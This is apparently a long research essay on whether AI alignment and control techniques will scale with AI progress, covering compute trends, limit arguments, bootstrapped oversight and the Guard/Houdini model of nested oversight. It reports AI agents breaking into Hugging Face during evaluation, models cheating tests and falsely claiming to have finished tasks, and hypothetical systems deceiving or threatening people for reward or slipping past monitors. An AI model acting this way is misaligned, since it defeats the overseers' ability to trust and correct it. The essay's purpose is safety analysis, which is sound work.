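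The assumption about rewards works the same way. Researchers hold the reward fixed, let the optimiser improve, and look for the point at which high reward no longer indicates good results. This shows them what better reward engineering would have to achieve. If they assumed that reward engineering would improve by itself, they would learn nothing from the exercise.

A result that depends on a working assumption is misleading when quoted as a forecast. The reward button fails if learners improve and the button doesn't, but we can't infer from this how likely a company is to be in that position. Companies do change their rewards. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a system can earn reward. Christiano was right that a standstill was implausible. It is less clear how much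 this spending helps control. An environment that rewards code for passing its tests makes it easier to train a system on an objective that is simple to measure. If nothing similar exists for objectives that are hard to measure, the gap Christiano worried about grows.

Mistaking a prediction for a working assumption is more dangerous than the reverse. Christiano's guess that doing nothing would suffice was a prediction, and anyone who adopts it as a working assumption has no reason to look for problems. The guess has also held up poorly in at least one case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. One could defend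 the guess because these measures were mostly extra engineering and required no new insight into control, but they were still much more than doing nothing.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends mainly on predictions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out five assumptions about how developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what each implies for the plan. It defines AGI as a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under the plan, developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI systems to help people judge its outputs. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case that fails, developers also monitor the model and restrict what it can access.

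**The current paradigm continues.** Shah and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to keep coming from learning and search, with increasing computing power and data and more efficient algorithms. They note that training compute for the largest models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, faster than mobile phone adoption (2× a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3×) at their peaks. For future growth, they rely on Sevilla and colleagues, who examined electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a training step takes, and found that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would be feasible by 2030. Any rival paradigm would also start with far less money and far fewer trained people.

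Recent figures are consistent with the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and calculates that, if it continued, training compute would reach about 3,000 times today's level by 2030.

The best reason to doubt that growth will continue at this rate is that it has outpaced the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. Longer training explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year and will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Without longer training, the 5× growth would be about 3.6×, still well above 2.5×. Developers can make up the difference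 for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, once the top companies use most of the chips, their growth will depend more directly on total production.

By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. But a supply limit expected around 2027 would not be visible yet.

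If progress within the paradigm nearly stops, the plan's failure does little harm, because the dangerous capabilities it prepares for won't arrive soon. If a different paradigm takes over, Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. They also acknowledge that rising costs give people a reason to look for cheaper alternatives.

**AI has no human ceiling.** The plan assumes that systems will keep improving after they match the best people, and cites as evidence that machines have already passed people at several tasks. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, so it would be expected to score 98.8% against the highest-rated player in history. AlphaFold predicts protein structures more accurately than any scientist. Shah and colleagues add that systems are becoming more general, and that they looked for a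 principled argument for a ceiling and found none.

Their examples support the inference less strongly because training in those domains never has to rely on anyone's opinion. Chess has a definite winner, and laboratories can measure a protein's structure. In work that only people can judge, a system might improve until people can no longer recognise better output, and then learn mainly to impress them. This would limit the training signal, not intelligence, and may well be temporary. If there is a ceiling, DeepMind will have spent more than necessary on AI-assisted oversight. Some of that spending might still be useful, since a million systems of human ability would produce far more work than people could check.

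**Timelines are uncertain, and forecasts can change quickly.** Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030, but also that it will arrive much later. Surveys asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 older predictions about AI and could not distinguish the experts' from the non-experts'.

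An assumption this broad is hard to refute, but the only part that affects the plan is the claim that AGI *might* come soon. Because of it, Shah and colleagues concentrate on "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to current training methods, and leave out slower work such as formal methods and the theory of agents. If AGI is decades away, this would be a poor way for the whole field to divide its effort, though it may still be sensible for a company that trains frontier models now.

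**Progress may accelerate.** AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would do the research better still. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers $c$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta + 1}$$

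Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\lambda$ measures how much additional research effort helps, $\beta$ measures how fast further improvements become harder, and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. If $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, each doubling of $A$ takes less time than the one before. With $\lambda = 1$, each doubling takes about 11% less time if $r = 1.2$ and about 15% more if $r = 0.83$.

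The value 0.83 comes from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess, which has a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for other fields, such as computer vision, were above 1, but not statistically significantly so. The data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or progress fizzling out. Researchers who have studied the prospects for growth also disagree. Nordhaus thinks rapid acceleration is a century or more away, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

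The model leaves out experiments. If researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, a fixed stock of computers will slow them down however clever they are. But Epoch AI points out that some analyses assumed software progress of only 3× a year, which is probably too low, and a higher rate makes an explosion more likely. The newsletter reaches no firm conclusion about the net effect.

DeepMind loses little if acceleration never happens, since AI help with safety research would be useful anyway. The plan is in more danger if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Shah and colleagues expect the two to speed up at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks like running experiments. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to automate because safety is harder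 to measure, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour. If so, people would have less and less time to repair their safety techniques between generations of AI.

The most important assumption for extrapolation is that **capabilities are approximately continuous**, meaning that steady increases in computing power, data and research effort bring no large sudden jumps in general capability. This doesn't limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, ten years' progress in that year would be consistent with the assumption.

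Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate some surprises in model capabilities, as long as no single step takes a model from complete inability to reliable success, the surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each is confined to a narrow skill. A model that suddenly gains one skill will probably lack others it would need for a complicated and dangerous task.

They offer several kinds of evidence for this.

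- Large jumps are rare in other technologies that many people are working to improve. When researchers divide a problem into many parts, a breakthrough on one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.
- Broad measures of AI capability are fairly predictable. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments with 20 times less compute.
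- Dramatic jumps on single tasks are uncommon. Shah and colleagues searched for cases where a model went from chance to over 90% in one step and found only a few. The two they describe, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, both involved roughly ten times more training compute or above.
- Some jumps are products of the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if every part is right. If a model's accuracy on each part improves from 80% to 95%, its score on whole answers goes from about 11% to about 60%.

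The last point is less reassuring than it seems, as Shah and colleagues recognise. Users care whether the whole program runs, so the score that jumps is often the one that matters. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. Another worry is that somebody outside the company may discover a new way of prompting a model already in use, giving millions of users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

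If approximate continuity is false, DeepMind can't rely on testing its methods on each generation of AI systems and correcting them before the next. It would have to prepare for arbitrarily capable systems, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible in the extreme case. Their evidence for continuity is also about capabilities, and benchmark trends alone can't rule out a safety method failing suddenly while capabilities grow smoothly.

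### What the lists caught and what they missed

Christiano's short list did well on computers, although faster computers explain only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, far less than the 5× annual growth in training compute. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, and training costs have risen 3.5× a year. Someone who extrapolated from hardware alone would have greatly underestimated how much compute developers would use.

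The other two items on the list were very unequal, at least in pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Better optimisers reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale they tested.

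The change of model class was different, because the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, over the older LSTM grew with the amount of compute. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured logarithmically. Developers with more compute therefore benefited most from the richer model class, so these two kinds of progress can't be treated as separate. The result needs caution, however, because the models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and, as Epoch AI notes, the conclusion involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute.

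Estimates of the current rate of efficiency gains range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from falling prices for a given benchmark score, removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and arrives at about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this beside two similar estimates, with the required compute halving every six to eight months. The agreement among these estimates overstates how precisely the rate is known. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses partly subjective weights to estimate that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 60× a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to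 50×, and attributes much of the progress to better data.

These estimates vary partly because they measure somewhat different things. They also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. For instance, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because it had too little data to test the alternative in detail. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong for the largest gains.

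Christiano's examples did not include reasoning at run time, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Since the first such models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. His first way of widening the list, which was to consider existing techniques that were still impractical, would have covered it. Game-playing programs had long improved by searching for longer before each move, but applying that to language was impractical in 2015. It is uncertain how long this kind of progress can continue. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years.

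Reasoning models were already in use when DeepMind published its plan, so including them took no foresight. Shah and colleagues did set aside the possibility that a model that reasons for long enough might revise its basic concepts after training, and that its goals might change as a result. They judged run-time reasoning too weak for this in early 2025, partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot, and recommended monitoring that ability. Anyone who relies on that judgment has to recheck it with each generation of models.

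The 2015 examples also did not include agents that work for hours or large numbers of agents working together. Shah and colleagues later warned, though, that dangerous capabilities might arise from the interaction of many components, none of which is dangerous alone. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on both, based on its own measurements of its own staff's use. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and some researchers were running four or more agents at once. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

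DeepMind's list anticipated AI research by AI better than any other development. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI finds that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its code, and press accounts put the share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder).

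None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the project's speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, since human code review is now its bottleneck. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures, and that computing power may become a more important constraint.

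A review bottleneck is a control problem as well as a productivity problem. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation can narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and people who write less code have more time to check it. It can also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and people who stop writing code lose the understanding they need to find mistakes. Anthropic's bottleneck suggests that the need for review is growing quickly, but a company may have no oversight gap until it stops waiting for its reviewers.

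### Choosing a reasonable assumption

Most techniques depend more on some kinds of progress than on others. The table lists each kind discussed above with the techniques it threatens most.

| Kind of progress | Evidence | Who disputes or qualifies it | Control techniques it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 5× a year since 2020 (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI: growth could slow after 2027 | Human ratings and reward models, once systems know more than their judges; imitation, which falls behind |
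| More efficient algorithms and better data | About 3× a year (*The Price of Progress*); best guess 10× (Epoch AI) | Gundlach: 1.6×; MIRI: 60× | Any technique whose safe range is stated in raw compute |
| Reasoning at run time | Index gains of 14 points a year, against 6 without it (Epoch AI) | OpenAI and Anthropic, on how long they can keep up the pace | Checks on the final answer alone; reading the model's reasoning, if it stops reflecting what the model does |
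| Longer autonomous work | Rising success rates, self-reported (OpenAI) | OpenAI itself: people intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Approval of each step; a single reward at the end of a long task |
| Many agents at once | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, self-reported (OpenAI) | OpenAI itself: usage is not the same as research progress | Human review; monitors that watch one agent at a time |
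| AI doing AI research | "Research intern" goal reached, self-reported (OpenAI) | Epoch AI: computing power may be a bottleneck | Any technique that people must repair between generations |

Forecasts of whether a control technique will scale should assume the kind of progress that threatens what the technique relies on, even if another kind has better data. For example, if a technique requires engineers to approve each of an agent's actions, the number of actions matters far more than training compute, even though training compute has a long and fairly reliable record.

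The change should also exist already in some form. Game-playing programs used run-time reasoning years before it worked in language models, and agents could complete short tasks before long ones. A useful way to find the next change is to look for what already works but costs too much. This will miss developments that depend on a truly new idea, and a careful claim should explicitly exclude those.

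Years are a poor unit for stating how much progress to assume. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency growing between 2× and 50×, effective compute grows between 10× and 250× a year. A technique shown to work across a hundredfold increase would then keep working for two years at the slowest growth rate and about ten months at the fastest. This calculation also assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale. It is safer to state how large an increase in effective compute the technique can handle, and to give the date as a separate, much less certain estimate.

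How much evidence an assumption needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. If DeepMind is wrong about continued growth, the stall would give it more time. Being wrong about approximate continuity would be more serious, since its plan depends on having a chance to correct mistakes. A working assumption needs very little evidence if it makes it harder for a technique to succeed, as Christiano's assumption about rewards does, but one that makes success easier, such as the assumption that people will improve the reward in time, has to be defended as a prediction.

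Finally, several kinds of progress usually arrive together, and their effects can multiply. If agents work on tasks ten times as long and a company runs ten times as many of them, its reviewers have a hundred times as much work to check. A technique that passed a separate test for each change could still fail when both happen together.

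## Extrapolating one generation at a time or to the limit

After choosing which kind of progress to assume, one still has to decide how much of it to assume. In a limit argument, one assumes that AI improves without end and asks whether the technique would still be safe. In a step-by-step argument, one considers only the next generation of AI and relies on that generation to help with the one after it. A limit argument doesn't require a forecast of when the technique will fail, but few techniques meet that standard. The standard for a step-by-step argument is much lower, but the argument can fail at any step.

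### A system without limits

For systems that learn from feedback, Christiano took the limit by imagining a system that chooses the output with the highest reward. The test is whether people would want that output, regardless of how training could find it. With the reward button, the best output is whatever gets the button pressed most, so the system would deceive or threaten people whenever that earned more presses than honest work. The imitating car would predict the expert perfectly, so it would drive as safely as the expert and brake just as late. Neither conclusion depends on how good machine learning will be in a given year.

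Christiano thought this way of looking at scalability was distinctive to MIRI and a great aspect of its methodology. MIRI's version covers systems that optimise any precisely defined objective, not just a reward.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) took the idea to its extreme. He holds that an advanced AI should remain aligned even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it, or that it should at least fail safely, for instance by pausing to ask its user. He says that if its designers can predict that it would do harm with unlimited power, they should treat this as a bug, however sure they are that it will never have such power.

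He compares this to rocket software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers would still be concerned, because they would conclude that the code handles some general case wrongly and that the planets are just the example they happened to find.

The analogy works for faults that don't depend on how hard the system is working, but less well for limits of strength. Every bridge would collapse under a heavy enough load, and engineers don't call that a bug if no lorry weighs that much. Yudkowsky partly answers this by requiring only that the AI detect that something very strange has happened and shut itself down, much as a bridge could have a sensor that closes the road. The AI doesn't have to use unlimited power well, or even use it at all.

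The test changes designs. For example, programmers might plan to watch for unexpected gains in capability and pause the AI if they see one, but this assumes that no gain will come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI itself stop whenever it acquires a capability that nobody has approved. He also prefers a narrow list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes options that nobody thought of by default. He considers it a bug if an AI searches for a way around a security measure, even if the search is certain to fail.

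He doesn't object to estimating what an AI can do, as long as its safety doesn't rest mainly on the estimate. Designers might put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to want unapproved communication starts to want it. The cage is a backup, and they should design the AI assuming the cage will fail.

### What passing and failing tell us

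The limit argument avoids the over-optimism about breaking points that worried Christiano, because it only requires judging whether a technique breaks, not when. But a technique that fails in the limit may still be good enough for every system anyone builds. For example, weak-to-strong training often works in practice, although a student that matched its supervisor's labels perfectly would do no better than the supervisor. Failure in the limit shows that a breaking point exists, but it could come next year or lie far beyond anything physics allows. Shah and colleagues therefore plan only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scales, and leave more powerful ones for later.

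Passing is also not conclusive, because a technique can be safe at the limit and unsafe on the way there. A system that drives by predicting what a careful driver would do may hit a wall if its predictions are mediocre, even though perfect predictions would make it drive carefully. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, about a plan that relied on imitating people. He agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and found this the most interesting part of Christiano's plan. But he didn't know how quickly that guarantee would weaken as the imitation became less exact.

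How much of the guarantee survives depends on what "less exact" means. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent, Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee mostly survives. If the copy's outputs are only numerically close to the person's, he expects to lose the guarantee quickly, because an adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes. If the copy only passes for human in conversation, there is no guarantee against anything that people can't detect.

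He also argued that exact imitation is harder than superior ability. It is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't tell from a particular master's than to build one that beats him. If that's right, developers will have systems that are better than people at many things long before they have the perfect imitator whose safety the limit argument establishes, and the argument has little bearing on those earlier systems.

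### Unequal parts

The omnipotence test gives the whole AI unlimited power at once. In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Christiano asked whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world with many AI systems, would have to be safe even if only one subsystem or system became omniscient. He thought this would be a nice but ambitious property, and wasn't convinced that it mattered much. He didn't expect huge differences in power to arise in normal operation without the AI systems that were designing the new ones noticing. So whether it is useful to design for such differences depends on how plausible they are, which is an empirical question.

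He anticipated the objection that if a design fails when the difference is large enough, nobody should trust that the real difference is small enough. He didn't find this compelling in cases where people can say fairly precisely how large a difference is too large.

Yudkowsky apparently replied that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B. The system should detect that A is getting too far ahead, and limit A or shut down. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the AI safe if A became far more powerful than B. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano had called this situation unlikely, not safe.

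The third commenter seems right, and the exchange shows how a limit argument and a forecast can fail to address each other. Christiano had no mechanism for the extreme case because he didn't think he needed one. Anyone relying on his answer would have to say how large a difference the design tolerates and show that people or their AI systems would notice before it grew larger. Yudkowsky's answer also has a difficulty, because whatever detects that A is too far ahead is itself part of the system, and if A has outgrown everything else, it may have outgrown the detector.

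### Letting each generation help with the next

Christiano's reply already assumes that AI systems will design and check other AI systems. The step-by-step argument makes this the main source of safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how such a plan would work, although they are sceptical of it.

In one description of bootstrapping, a developer builds a series of agents, each more capable than the one before, starting with Agent 0. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, in which they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the work on Agent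 N+2.

Extrapolating one generation at a time works like mathematical induction. Agent 0 has to be free of scheming, and each agent's good behaviour has to carry over to the next. Shah and colleagues say that developers could adapt their plan to build an AI that can do safety research, though this is not the plan's main aim.

The induction works only if the steps are small, errors don't accumulate, and people can check the help they receive. A step is small enough if Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Approximate continuity gives some reason to expect this, but it only rules out large jumps from small increases in input. A developer that multiplies its computing power by a hundred between generations can still take too large a step.

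Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are prone to systematic human error. Alignment research is hard to check because it contains many of these error-prone tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

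Mistakes in such work may be harder to find when AI does it. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, so the model under test can tell that it is being tested. Eventually, a safety argument may use concepts that no person can understand.

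They cite some evidence that current agents can't simply be trusted. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Both figures come from the models' developers. Cheating on an impossible task is fairly easy to catch, since any claim of success must be false, but cheating on a research question whose answer nobody knows would be much harder to catch.

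Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Even if Agent N+1 is perfectly honest, the induction could fail because the agent's research is too difficult to check.

### Whether a group inherits its members' alignment

Christiano's plan, capability amplification, was to build a stronger system out of many weaker ones. In his replies to *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he describes three steps: build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and repeat.

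Yudkowsky's main objection was that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned. Suppose each agent works for a single day and passes on its notes, and the group designs something that no member understands. The members' good intentions can't guide the design, because none of them can tell whether it will do good or harm. His example was a training algorithm that requires calculus, designed by agents who can learn no more than algebra in their one day.

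Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation without realising it, and that the plan would fail if they did. But he didn't accept that this happens by default. He thought misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, which the plan is meant to avoid introducing. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided into small pieces, and hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results. Until someone does this, arguing that the next step is safe because each part is aligned also requires a reason to think that combining the parts adds no new pressure.

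### How errors add up

Suppose each of the $n$ steps in a chain succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins everything after it. The whole chain then succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

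A developer who is 95% sure of succeeding with each generation has only about a 60% chance of succeeding with ten in a row. To be 99% sure of all ten, it would need to be about 99.9% sure of each one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express this as a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. The half-life is 69 steps if each step has a 1% chance of permanent failure, and between 13 and 14 steps if the chance is 5%. With a new generation every six months, those half-lives would be about 34 years and less than seven years. Standards in other industries are much stricter. As Engels and colleagues note, the United States requires the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 a year.

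Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can be too pessimistic. If the steps succeed or fail for the same reason, they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, one flaw would ruin either every step or none, so ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success also have a 95% chance of all succeeding. The overall chance of success is also higher if people can find and repair an error after it has passed to the next generation.

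Correlation is much less desirable within a step, where developers combine many pieces of evidence about one agent. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it 30% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to make this worse, because copies of one agent share the same training and blind spots. The overall assessment could be far too confident even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

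People disagree more about how easily errors can be repaired. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks such feedback in a safe form, since a mistaken assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says the most concerning behaviours are still difficult to identify before release.

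These incidents also have a more hopeful reading. An error got past the checks, people found it, and the next round of checks covers it. A step-by-step approach should work this way, provided the errors that get through are small enough for people to survive them, as they have been so far. Whether they stay small depends on what the systems can do by the time somebody notices, so the size of each step matters as much as its reliability.

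### A model of nested oversight

The table of powers assumes that a step's chance of success doesn't depend on its size. In reality, smaller steps should be safer, but there will be more of them. Engels and colleagues built a model of this trade-off. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a stronger system that tries to defeat the oversight, which they call Houdini. They estimate each player's skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

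$$p(E_G, E_H) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating. The chance falls to one in eleven if the Guard is rated 400 points lower and rises to ten in eleven if it is rated 400 points higher.

Every model has a general rating and two ratings for each game, one for playing as the Guard and one for playing as Houdini. The general rating $g$ comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The model relates skill at a game to general ability as follows:

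$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A player with capability below $g_1$ can't play properly, and small improvements don't help. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as anyone can, as in noughts and crosses. Between the two, skill rises linearly with slope $\alpha$. Engels and colleagues tested this on a simple counting game with a known best strategy and found all three regions, with some deviations among the weaker models.

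To oversee a system far stronger than the Guard, they divide the difference in general ability into $n$ equal steps. The Guard oversees a slightly stronger system, which becomes the Guard for the next step, and so on. Let $\Delta$ be the general gap between the first Guard and the final target, and $D$ the gap between them in skill at the game itself. If the slopes for Guard and Houdini are $m_G$ and $m_H$, the ratings at step $j$ (counting from 0) are

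$$G_j = \frac{j\,m_G\,\Delta}{n}, \qquad H_j = D - m_H\Delta + \frac{(j+1)\,m_H\,\Delta}{n}$$

Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of $p(G_j, H_j)$ over all $n$ steps.

For example, suppose both slopes are 1, the general gap is 400, and the gap in the game is 0. The target is then much more capable than the first Guard in general, but no better at this game. The difference $H_j - G_j$ is $-400 + 400/n$ at every step, which gives the following results.

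| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 points | 88.8% | 30.6% |

In this model, two steps are better than one because each is much easier, but adding more than two lowers the Guard's overall chance of success. The Guard's lead never exceeds 400 points, however small the steps are, so its chance of winning any one step never exceeds ten in eleven. Each added step is another one it has to win.

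Bootstrapping can even lower the chance of success from the first added step. If the gap in the game is also 400, so that the Guard has no advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case when both slopes are 1. Bootstrapping therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer.

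Engels and colleagues then measured the slopes in four games played by language models. In Mafia, a party game, players try to identify a hidden culprit. In Debate, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer reviews programs for hidden faults. Wargames is a simulated contest in text. The success rates below are for a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

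| Game | How skill rises with general ability | Success at a gap of 400 | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | The overseer improves, the debaters stay flat | 51.7% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the overseer more slowly | 10.0% | Two in a middle range, then one |
| Wargames | The overseer improves, its opponent stays flat | 9.4% | Rises |

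The rates fall further for larger gaps. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest rate, but it is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The slopes are perhaps more useful than the rates. They suggest looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from additional ability than its opponent does.

The figures can't be read as the chance that real oversight will fail. The games are simple, and the opponents were prompted to win, whereas a misaligned system would have acquired its aims in training. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like, and the fits assume that neither side reaches a plateau. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and calculated the longer chains by assuming that the steps are independent. In practice, a failure at one step could well affect the next.

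The model also leaves out much of the help expected under the step-by-step argument. In the model, a Guard that wins its game against the next system simply hands over to a trusted successor. In Bowkis and colleagues' plan, the current generation has to find ways of *making* the next one trustworthy, which is a different skill.

### AI systems that do alignment research

The best evidence about that skill comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. Most of those models were small, with two to seven billion parameters.

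For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the tests as training data.

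A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untreated model and a perfect result. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so a method must make progress on every test to score well. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

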